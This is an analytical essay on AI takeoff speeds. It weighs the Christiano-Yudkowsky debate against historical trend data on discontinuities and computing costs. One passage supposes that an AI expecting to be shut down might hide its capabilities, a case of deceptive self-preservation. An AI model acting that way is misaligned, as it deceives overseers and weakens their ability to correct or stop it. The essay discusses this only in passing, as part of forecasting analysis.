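# Judging whether AI progress is gradual by comparison with computing hardware, solar power, nuclear power and nuclear weapons

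## What the comparison is meant to settle

Forecasters often search the long records of the cost and capabilities of computer chips, solar panels, nuclear reactors and atomic bombs for clues about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will advance in small steps or sudden jumps. They disagree most about the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A *gradualist* expects very powerful AI to follow slightly weaker AI that already had almost as large an effect on the world. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of one of the main exchanges on the subject, uses "catastrophist" for someone who thinks the decisive AI system may have no predecessor that mattered much.

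In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated whether AI progress would be gradual with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson thought an AI revolution would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with each invention opening the way to the next over decades, while Yudkowsky thought it would take between a few hours and a few years. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took up the gradualist side in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds", though Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

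Whether AI progress is gradual matters mainly because it affects how much warning people will have. If weaker systems come first and have large effects, people can test them, see how they misbehave, and involve governments before the situation becomes dangerous. If the takeoff is sudden, safety methods have to be ready before there are any systems to try them on, and whoever has the first system may control what happens next. Alexander concludes that the slower the takeoff you expect, the less you should worry about getting every technical detail right beforehand, and the more you should work on steering governments and companies.

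Gradual progress is not necessarily safe, though. A slow takeoff probably leaves several powerful systems competing with one another, and some of them may not do what their makers intended. Warning also helps only if people act on it. In 2021, Yudkowsky gave the example of Covid-19, which came in fairly predictable waves, yet governments still did not rush to build more vaccine factories.

### Fast, accelerating, discontinuous

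Someone who says AI progress is "fast" may mean that it is happening quickly, that it is speeding up, or that it comes in jumps. Each claim needs different evidence. Three invented histories can illustrate the difference. In each, some measure of a technology stands at 100 in the first year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 8,100 | 24,300 |
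| Accelerating | 100 | 110 | 132 | 172 | 240 | 360 |
| Discontinuous | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 212 | 216 |

The fast series triples every year. It rises very steeply, but anyone who saw the first three values could have predicted the rest exactly by assuming the tripling would continue.

In the accelerating series, growth is 10 per cent in the first interval, then 20, 30, 40 and 50. A forecaster who assumed a steady 10 per cent would have expected about 161 in year six, less than half the actual figure, though no single year stands out. The forecaster missed a *change of rate*, a lasting rise or fall in the speed of a trend, which here happened every year.

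The discontinuous series grows by about 2 per cent a year, except between years four and five, when it doubles. At 2 per cent a year, doubling would take 35 years. The jump is a *discontinuity*, a single advance that puts a measure far above where its earlier trend would have put it at that date. Even so, this series is the lowest of the three by year six, so "discontinuous" does not mean "enormous". Real histories can combine these patterns, with a jump followed by faster growth, or fast growth that slows.

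The vocabulary of the AI debate blurs these distinctions. Christiano's test for what he called slow takeoff is whether world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. By Alexander's figure, output now doubles about every 25 years, or just under 3 per cent growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, so even the "slow" scenario includes growth more than six times as fast as today's, followed by faster growth still. Christiano's term refers to the existence of this intermediate stage, which would not feel slow to people living through it.

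Alexander returned to this in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), an essay on a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson thinks "slow takeoff" is a misleading name. Alexander, who had used the label himself, illustrates why with the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps if you examine it a millimetre at a time but is still dangerous to ski down. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. That forecast doesn't require a sudden jump, but it would leave governments about as much time as they often take to pass one law.

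A smooth curve can also have abrupt effects. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it climbs from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about improvement on some benchmark (a standard test for AI systems). In the year it climbs from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. The growth rate is the same in both years, but the values fall at different points relative to human intelligence. He adds that researchers might measure this quantity only vaguely at the time, and that the history would look perfectly regular once they identified the right scale. This seems to be a large part of what Yudkowsky means when he grants that progress may look continuous in retrospect but denies that this gives anyone much comfort.

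He also doubts that the intermediate stage would show up in economic output at all. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work, so a useful system might add little to output before a far more dangerous one appears. An AI that expected people to shut it down might also hide how capable it was. In both cases ability rises steadily while the visible measure stays flat until very late. Whether progress is gradual therefore depends on what is being measured, and gradual progress in one quantity may give no warning of a sudden change in another. This does not show that ability itself will jump.

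### Christiano's argument and the reply about precursors

The argument of "Takeoff speeds" is short enough to set out in three lines:

1. A worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone has an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably have a slightly less capable one.
2. The slightly less capable AI would have almost as large an effect, on economic growth and on military power.
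3. So incredibly capable AI will arrive in a world that merely very capable AI has already transformed.

The first line needs support, since people do not build everything they could. Christiano argues that profit would be the motive. Suppose a developer can raise some sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, he argues, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, and to earn six months of enormous profits. As long as many well-funded competitors can see the opportunity, at least one of them will build the weaker version.

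Christiano also claimed that the argument has a great historical track record, and named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He said that if the arguments for a fast AI takeoff were anywhere near as strong as the arguments for expecting nuclear weapons to be discontinuous, he would be pretty persuaded, but he had not found them anywhere near that strong.

Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in September 2021, objecting mainly to its second premise. He argued that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the effect. No cryptocurrency running a year before Bitcoin, for example, had 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. He also objected that a weaker system comes "before" a stronger one whether the gap is five years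 or five days, and only the longer gap supports the gradualist's case.

Yudkowsky and Christiano are partly measuring different things. Yudkowsky's 95 per cent is a share of the ideas and components that the later system will contain, while Christiano's "slightly worse" is about performance. When Yudkowsky pressed him, Christiano said he had no strong view about precursors containing 90 per cent of the technology, only that whatever the decisive system does, earlier systems could do practically the same thing, less quickly or less well. Steam power shows how both can be right about what they are measuring. A locomotive missing one essential valve has nearly all its parts but does not move. Yet the successive engines of Savery, Newcomen and Watt were all complete machines. The early ones were so wasteful that they served mainly as pumps, and it took a long time before an engine could haul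 its own weight along a track. So a missing part can stop a particular machine from working without producing a jump in the best machine available. Whether there is a jump depends on whether anyone can build a complete but poor version first, which one has to check case by case.

Yudkowsky's favourite case came from evolution, not technology. He pointed out that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain machinery of humans but far less than a tenth of their effect on the planet. Christiano admits that this is the best analogy on the other side. He answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so a fairly small change could make a huge difference to those abilities. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales shoot up when it finally does so, but only because of the strange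 oversight. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should not overlook gains of that size.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. Natural selection did not select humans for building nuclear plants either, he argued, yet brains that evolved to chip handaxes and outwit other humans could build them anyway. He takes this as evidence that some small design changes have very wide effects, and that AI developers could come across one whatever they were aiming at. I think we know from the human case that such a change is possible, but not that one is likely in a field where thousands of people are searching for improvements. If Christiano is right about the reason, the histories most relevant to AI are those in which people were working hard to increase the quantity being graphed.

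Christiano thinks ordinary technology supports his view that AI progress will be gradual. Batteries, solar panels and computers improve year after year by amounts that don't surprise people who follow them. He says jumps happen mostly in areas where few people work and little money is at stake, and that inventions from those areas usually start out too poor to matter and grow into industries as they improve. Yudkowsky suspected that the examples were selected, because people who like smooth graphs can always find industries that have them. Christiano replied that he and others had been going through all the examples they could find, and asked for cases other than nuclear weapons.

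### Choosing the cases

Both men are arguing over a *reference class*, the set of past cases from which one takes a starting probability for a new case. A jump starts out unlikely if AI belongs with computers and solar panels, but not if it belongs with the atomic bomb. Alexander describes how easily this argument degenerates into what he calls "reference class tennis". One side compares AI to the computer, which took decades of piecemeal work to become useful, and the other compares it to the nuclear bomb, which went from impossible to city-killing in a day. The comparisons can become as weak as arguing that AI will be slow because a computer has a hard case, like a turtle.

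Examining what happened in each case, rather than just citing examples for each side, may help resolve the disagreement, at least in part. This means asking which quantity people were measuring, whether it departed from its earlier trend, and why. A few famous examples cannot show how often jumps occur, especially if they became famous because they suited one side of the argument. But the causes of those jumps can be compared with the conditions of AI development, which is not possible if all we have is a resemblance.

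The comparison uses computing hardware as an example of steady improvement, which continued for decades while the underlying components changed, and solar power as an example of a steady decline in cost. Nuclear power is an example of a stall, in which early technical success did not lead to continued rapid growth. Nuclear weapons are an example of a sudden jump, since they released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives. How strong a precedent they are depends partly on whether AI resembles a discovery in new physics, which Christiano and Yudkowsky were already disputing in 2021.

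## How to measure a jump, and how often technologies make one

From 2015 to 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, searched the histories of about twenty areas of technology for discontinuities. It wanted to know how often they happen, as a starting point for judging how likely one is in AI. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the rules for recognising a discontinuity as they stood in December 2019.

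### From a record to a number of years

The calculation goes like this:

1. Choose a measure. "The cotton gin" is too vague to test, so the researcher picks something countable, such as the pounds of cotton one person can gin in a day.
2. Collect the record values, meaning the best figure at each date that the sources firmly support. Where a source gives a range of 10 to 12, the entry is 10.
3. Fit a trend to the records that came before the one in question. This is normally a straight line, which adds the same amount every year, or an exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage every year. The rate is the average between the first and last records of the chosen period.
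4. Project that trend to the date of the new record.
5. Convert the excess into years. Work out how long the old trend would have taken to get from the last record to the new one, then subtract the years that actually went by.

AI Impacts illustrates this with a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a measure that stays flat for a century and then makes up exactly the missing progress does not count as having jumped.

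Exponential trends work the same way, with doublings in place of units. Suppose a measure doubles every five years, and one year after the last record someone builds a device 64 times better. Sixty-four is six doublings, which take 30 years at the old pace. One year has passed, so the device is 29 years ahead of trend. In general the size of the jump is

doubling time × log₂(new record ÷ last record) − years elapsed.

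Stating the size of a jump in years lets us compare technologies as different as bridges and explosives. The size then depends on how slow the old trend was as well as on how good the new device is. A 64-fold improvement would be a jump of five years in a measure that had doubled every year, but 299 years in one that had doubled every fifty years.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and one of 100 years or more "large". It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend. This last test is a matter of opinion, but something like it is necessary because when the earlier records are few or scattered, almost any new one will fall off whatever trend line you draw through them, and a gap of fifty years may mean very little.

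The method leaves out the moment when a measure begins. The first scooter took the number of scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities) treats such beginnings separately because every new thing has one. It argues that if the new thing matters, some broader and older measure should jump as well. For example, an AI with a new and valuable ability should cause a jump in how well people can turn resources into profit.

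### Choices that change the answer

The choice of curve, how far back it starts and what it measures can each change the size of the jump. Suppose the earlier records for the invented device were 1, 2, 4 and 8, at five-year intervals, and the new one, a year later, is 512. On an exponential trend, the jump is 29 years, which is moderate. On a straight line from 1 to 8, the measure had been gaining 7 units every 15 years, so the extra 504 units represent 1,080 years of progress and the jump is 1,079 years.

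The result also depends on where an exponential curve starts. If the measure had taken a century to rise from 0.5 to 1 before the doublings began, the average over the whole 115 years would be about one doubling every 29 years, and the same device would be more than 170 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts tends to choose exponential curves in doubtful cases, and starts a new trend when growth seems to have sped up permanently. These are sensible habits, but another researcher could choose differently.

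Real cases are just as sensitive to the choice of trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) finds eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 if growth is expected to be linear or exponential. A hyperbola, a curve that steepens without limit as it approaches a particular date, fits the same records with no jumps of more than ten years. The SS Great Eastern, a civilian steamship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was around 400 years ahead of the ordinary trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola.

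The hyperbola is a poor defense of the claim that progress was smooth, though. Katja Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the curve was heading for arbitrarily large ships in the late 1860s, yet it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern. With enough freedom to choose the curve after the fact, one can remove nearly any jump. Two useful checks are whether anyone would have trusted the curve beforehand and whether it kept fitting later data.

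The size of the jumps in land speed records depends on the time window used to measure the previous trend. No jump exceeds ten years when measured against average progress since the first record. If the researcher treats periods of slow and fast progress as separate trends, four jumps of 12 to 25 years appear. Under either method, the important event was the change of rate when jet-propelled cars arrived, from 1.8 miles per hour a year just before to 164 miles per hour a year afterwards.

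The choice of measure can matter even more. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, a record that had barely moved since the pyramids, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure standing at the time. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was over 2,000 years ahead of trend in the speed of sending 140 characters across the ocean. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons made an enormous jump in energy per kilogram but no clear jump in cost.

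### What the survey found

Grace's update gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 in the summary; the percentages use 38. Ten events caused large robust jumps:

| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
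| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
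| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Another five caused moderate robust jumps: the warship HMS Warrior, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, pellets that rocket engineers shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper. A further 48 events produced jumps of ten years or more, but the trends before them were too irregular for Grace to think the results remarkable. She expected many small errors in the data, but would have been surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three of the robust events.

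Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large robust jump. On average, a trend had about one chance in a thousand of such a jump in any year, but these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

An invention's fame is a bad guide to whether it caused a jump. Penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. It seems to have been not much more effective than the previous drug, though far less unpleasant to take. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the data are poor, and two obscure earlier gins look like much bigger advances. Particle accelerators and telecommunications cables improved without ever jumping ten years ahead of trend.

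### What the jumps had in common

Most of the jumps were in what AI Impacts calls product features, qualities that are good to have but aren't a product's main purpose. Ship size is an example, since shipowners mainly want to carry goods at a profit. The sixteen product features in the survey averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the doubtful ones, against 0.7 for the other 22 measures. The Great Eastern, which made a jump in ship size, never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun threw shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was around one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and its makers apparently wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Both could probably have been built earlier, but nobody had thought them worth building.

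This fits Christiano's view that jumps are rare where many people are trying hard to improve the quantity in question, but it doesn't establish that view. Grace lists the effect of effort among the questions the survey left open. Only three of the measures tracked overall value for money. None of the three jumped, but they were also the hardest to get data on, so a jump would have been easy to miss.

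Four of the ten large events involved crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes got faster year by year after 1903, but they could not compete with ships for the Atlantic speed record until they reached a threshold range of about 1,600 miles without stopping. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have flown that far, its speed of 30 miles per hour would have put it only about six years ahead of the liners. An aeroplane first had the range in 1919, so the record then reflected sixteen years of improvement in speed at once.

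The ballistic missile is an even clearer case. It coasts unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start out at about 7,000 knots to make even the shortest Atlantic crossing. A missile slow enough to keep to the old trend could not have crossed. Grace thinks that someone watching rocket speeds climb faster than aeroplane speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump. In such cases, fairly steady progress in one measure produces a jump in another, and people who watch only the second are more likely to be surprised.

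Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who have just seen a jump should expect fast progress over the next few years as well. The method may produce part of this pattern, because AI Impacts recognises a faster trend only at its third point and so still compares the second record of a new era with the old, slow trend. As a result, the pyramid at Meidum, the next record after Djoser, also counted as a large jump, though Grace judged that jump not robust.

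### Why the survey overstates the base rate

Nearly a third of the trends had a large robust jump, but this doesn't show how often ordinary technologies have one, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. The researchers received about ninety suggestions and followed up those that looked promising and had usable data, leaving about fifty unexamined or unfinished. They did exclude measures in which someone could deliberately create a jump, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to a particular street.

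AI Impacts therefore describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The bound is loose because some errors could make the figures too low. AI Impacts examined several trends for only part of their history, and missing records can make a real jump look like ordinary noise.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps when they compiled it. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever made a jump. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. Twelve of the plausible jumps seemed big to him, which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies. These include aviation, printing, aluminium, radar and nuclear weapons. Ceramics,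 condoms and roller coasters are among the 18 that probably made no jump.

His sample is fairer than AI Impacts' but his measurements are much weaker. He did not calculate years of progress, and he says that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. Some of the twelve depend on an unstated measure. Petroleum "took off" after 1850, for example, but the amount of a fuel that people burn rises sharply whenever it replaces a worse one, even if the cost of heating a house falls smoothly. The transistor is on the list because of the MOSFET, the type used in modern chips, and other readers doubted that it caused a jump in anything people were paying for.

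Sempere guessed that a third of the twelve technologies he thought had big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That makes four in 50, or 8 per cent, which he rounded to 10. One of AI Impacts' investigators replied with a rough check. The group had already studied seven of the twelve and found jumps in three, all large and robust. At that rate, about five of the twelve would have jumps, which again gives 10 per cent. Seven cases are very few, but the agreement is mildly reassuring.

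Sempere also considered whether the breadth of a category affects how often it shows a jump. "Robotics" covers many more technologies than "condoms", so at least one of them is more likely to have jumped. In his data, big jumps appeared in 24 per cent of both broad and narrow categories, but medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad ones. AI is a very broad category. Under this scheme, a jump in reading X-rays would count as a jump in AI, though it would be little evidence about a takeoff.

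Another reader thought the exercise close to useless. He argued that with enough hindsight and enough archives, researchers can make anything look continuous, because some small group was always tracking a number as it rose. He would rather ask whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, and gave the example of how European ships looked to the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had not explained jumps away like this. Radar went through several wartime versions, each better than the last, and he still counted it as a jump, partly because it changed the war for German submarines. The objection is right that even a smooth curve can have abrupt effects, which the calculation in years cannot capture.

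### From a whole history to one moment

Gradualists and their opponents disagree about what will happen around the time human-level AI arrives. Even a perfect figure for how many technologies ever jump would not settle this, because it would count jumps at any time, such as a big jump in AI in 1985 or one fifty years after the takeoff.

The simplest correction is to spread the risk over time. Suppose a field has a 24 per cent chance of a big jump over 100 years, with the same risk every year. The chance of one in a particular five-year period is then about 1.4 per cent. Sempere makes a similar calculation from waiting times. Excluding printing, his technologies took an average of 88 years to make their first big jump, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology, whichever was later. From this he infers a chance of roughly 1 per cent a year for technologies that jump at all, and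 so 0.1 per cent a year for a technology we know nothing else about. For AI he raised the estimates to a 30 per cent chance of ever having a large robust jump and, if it does, 2 per cent a year, which comes to about 3 per cent over five years. He admits he had no principled way to choose these numbers.

Spreading the risk over years probably underestimates it, however, because human-level AI is a level of ability, not a date. A jump is short but covers a wide range of levels, so it is much more likely to include a given level than a given year. In the invented example, the measure doubled nine times in sixteen years, from 1 to 512, and six of those doublings came in the last year. A year picked at random has a one in sixteen chance of containing the jump, while a doubling picked at random has a two in three chance of being part of it.

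The most useful figure in Grace's survey for this purpose is therefore the 14 per cent of progress that came in large robust jumps, not the 0.1 per cent chance per year. The 14 per cent is too high for an ordinary technology, again because of how AI Impacts chose its cases. Among the trends that jumped, the share was 38 per cent. Multiplying that by Sempere's 8 per cent of technologies gives a chance of about 3 per cent that a given level falls inside a jump, and multiplying it by his 24 per cent gives about 9 per cent. These estimates combine Grace's trends with Sempere's technologies, so they show only the rough size of the chance.

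Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the 2021 discussions, had reached a number in the same range by judgement. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* records his reply to Sempere that 24 per cent for a jump over a field's whole history was compatible with something like 5 per cent for one at the point where AI reaches human level. He gave three reasons for going lower still. People have worked on AI for some sixty years, and easy breakthroughs should become rarer as more effort goes into a field. The jump that worries Yudkowsky, from AI that changes little to AI that can kill everyone, is also far bigger than most of Sempere's twelve. Finally, nobody could point to anything that seemed likely to cause a jump in AI, whereas he thought people could have predicted nuclear weapons and spaceflight from the physics. Shah added that this last impression might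 just be hindsight.

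## Computing hardware: steady improvement from changing components

Computing hardware is the best-documented example of gradual progress. The cost of a calculation has fallen quickly since the 1940s, even though engineers have replaced the components that do the calculating several times. This history is also more relevant than most because AI runs on computers. But progress has been less steady than its reputation suggests, and how steady it looks depends on what you measure.

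### What to count

The most famous measure is the number of transistors, or tiny electrical switches, on a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that this number had doubled every year since the invention of the integrated circuit, a chip that carries many transistors. Ten years later he thought the pace had slowed, and *Moore's law* now usually means a doubling about every two years. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for the first logic chip in 1971 and 42 million for the Pentium 4 in 2000, a doubling almost exactly every two years.

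Counting transistors doesn't work for machines that had none, and buyers don't want transistors for their own sake. Computations per second can be measured for any machine, or for a person calculating by hand, but anyone can raise that figure by spending more. The fastest supercomputer of 2006 was about 53,000 times as powerful as a good personal computer, mostly because IBM had built it with 131,072 processors. Computations per joule of energy matter most when electricity is the bottleneck.

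Computations per dollar is the best measure for comparing hardware with AI. It applies to every component and adjusts for the size of the purchase. It is also close to what customers wanted and engineers tried to improve, which is the kind of quantity Christiano's argument is about. Its main drawback is that prices include the seller's profit, so the measure can change even when the technology doesn't.

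### Nordhaus's long series

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, traced this measure from hand arithmetic to the desktop computers of 2006. His unit is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. He rated early machines mostly by how long they took to add. For computers from the Second World War until about 1975, he used a formula that also accounts for memory and the time spent getting data in and out. For later computers, he used standard test programs. His data on 253 devices came from sources including an adding-machine company's 1909 booklet, US Army technical manuals and later compilations by computer scientists. He calculated costs by spreading each machine's price over its working life and adding estimated running costs.

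Chaining different tests together like this could introduce a large error over a trillionfold improvement. Nordhaus checked by having a Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion his index gave. The data from before 1945 are much weaker. He found performance figures for 32 early technologies but considered only 12 reasonably reliable, and estimates for early machines could differ by a factor of three.

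The best mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. A statistical test dates the shift to much faster improvement to 1944, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well. The table converts Nordhaus's logarithmic rates into ordinary percentages.

| Period | Fall in cost per computation, per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
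| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

The cost of computing fell in every period, but at very different speeds. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the trend of the previous ten years would have expected it to fall about ninefold by 1995. On Nordhaus's estimates it fell about 1,700-fold, which would have taken 34 years at the old rate. The gain accumulated over the whole decade, so this was a change of rate rather than a sudden jump, but the forecast would still have been wrong by a factor of nearly 200. Nordhaus could not explain why progress had slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

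### Was there a jump in the 1940s?

Nordhaus demonstrates a change of rate at the wartime break, although he calls it a "discontinuity". His regression fits connected straight segments on a logarithmic scale. An overnight jump could appear only as a steeper segment, so the regression can't distinguish it from a few years of fast growth.

His figures for the median machine in each period allow a rough test. The median cost of a million units of computing power fell from about $92 in 1900–39 to about $26 in the 1940s, in 2006 prices. At the earlier rate of roughly 1 per cent a year, that fall would have taken some 115 years. It took about 24, so AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of around 90 years.

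That is too generous, because the fall was 3.6-fold and estimates for early machines already disagree by a factor of three. The medians also combine many machines built over a decade, whereas a discontinuity has to come from a single advance. When a trend is this slow, a 12 per cent improvement is enough for a ten-year jump.

The case for a jump is stronger for speed than for cost. The median machine of the 1940s was 94 times as fast as its predecessor, a gain equal to about 190 years of progress at the earlier rate. Its cycle speed, the number of basic steps it took each second, was more than 30,000 times higher. Electronic switches were much faster than moving parts, but the first electronic computers were also very expensive, so most of the gain in speed does not show up in the cost figures.

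The change in the rate of improvement mattered more than any jump. The cost of computing fell by a factor of about 90 in the ten years after 1945.

### New components on the same curve

Several kinds of switch produced this progress. In Nordhaus's data, relays appear from 1939 to 1944, vacuum tubes from 1942 to 1961, transistors from 1956 to 1979, and microprocessors, which put a whole processor on an integrated circuit, from 1971 onwards. A relay switches by moving a metal contact, which limits its speed. A vacuum tube has no moving parts, but it needs a hot filament that uses a lot of power and eventually burns out. Separate transistors are small and run cool, but they have to be wired together individually. The integrated circuit removed most of that wiring.

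The usual explanation for the smooth overall curve is that each component follows its own S-shaped path, in which progress is slow at first, then rapid, then levels off. The combined curve keeps rising if the next component is ready before the current one stops improving. It stays smooth if the new component also starts at about the level the old one has reached.

Nordhaus's dates fit this explanation, since transistor machines appeared five years before the last vacuum-tube machine, and microprocessors appeared eight years before the last machine with separate transistors. But the dates don't prove it, because engineers may drop a component that is still improving if another is improving faster. Nordhaus also points out that the enormous gains of the three decades before 2006 came from refining one technology, the microprocessor, whose basic design dated from 1946. Changes of component therefore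 can't explain the fastest decade in the table.

Sempere listed the MOSFET, a transistor invented in 1959, as a possible big discontinuity. It is a good test of whether a major invention has to produce a visible jump. His critics replied that early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and that it took decades to exploit their great advantage, which was how small they could be made.

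Nordhaus's figures support the critics. A jump around 1959 would have made costs fall faster from 1955 to 1965 than in the decade before. Costs actually fell very slightly more slowly, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The microprocessors that arrived in 1971 didn't immediately speed up the decline either, since costs fell more slowly from 1975 to 1985 than in any other decade after the war.

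In a trend this fast, though, even a very abrupt improvement may not qualify as a discontinuity. At the pace of 1955–65, costs would have had to fall 70-fold at once to make a ten-year jump. A sudden tenfold fall would have equalled just over five years of progress.

The MOSFET could still have been important even though the curve is smooth, because without it costs might have stopped falling in the 1970s. Some inventions keep a trend going that would otherwise have ended, and you can see their effect only by comparing the real curve with the one that would have happened without them.

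### The effort behind the trend

Moore's law held partly because the semiconductor industry planned for it, publishing shared roadmaps from the early 1990s with target dates for each new generation of chips. A chip maker can't produce smaller transistors until other companies supply the right machines and materials, so a common timetable helped them all to be ready at the same time. It also gave each company less reason to aim far beyond the next step. The roadmaps can't fully explain the doubling of transistor counts, because it had already been going on for decades when they began.

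The industry also kept adding researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper, puts the fall in research productivity at about 6.8 per cent a year. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce that had stayed at its early-1970s size would now need about 36 years for each doubling.

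Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the paper, objects that the rising number of researchers is no surprise. After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as the original, so the next doubling is a far larger step than the first, and *Must-Read* sees no reason to expect it to take the same number of people. This is a fair objection to the idea that researchers have become worse at finding ideas. For forecasters, the lesson is still that the steady doubling depended on a steeply rising number of researchers. If the industry had stopped hiring, or had suddenly been able to hire a hundred times as many people, the trend would probably have changed. Yudkowsky also objects that the human researchers who did all this work were not themselves improving, which matters for what happens once AI does the research.

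### When processors stopped getting faster

Clock speed, one component of this improvement, visibly leveled off in the mid-2000s. Until then, chip makers had benefited from *Dennard scaling*, the rule that a chip's power consumption depends on its area and not on how many transistors it has, so they could double the number of transistors in the same area without using more power. The rule failed around 2004. After that, packing in more transistors and running them faster produced more heat than a chip could get rid of.

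Moore's law continued, so chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores are little help unless a job can be split into parts that run at the same time.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and measured both kinds of work. It also covered graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many simple processors, originally designed for video and games. Researchers have used GPUs for machine learning since about 2010. The table shows how many years the cost of computing took to halve. The first two rows are for general-purpose processors doing whole-number calculations.

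| | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | 2.7 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Many tasks at once | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| GPUs | – | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The 12.5 figure is very uncertain, and the true trend for single tasks after 2015 may have been flat. In another test of single tasks, which used decimal numbers, the cost rose after 2015, perhaps because AI and other scientific uses had increased demand for suitable chips.

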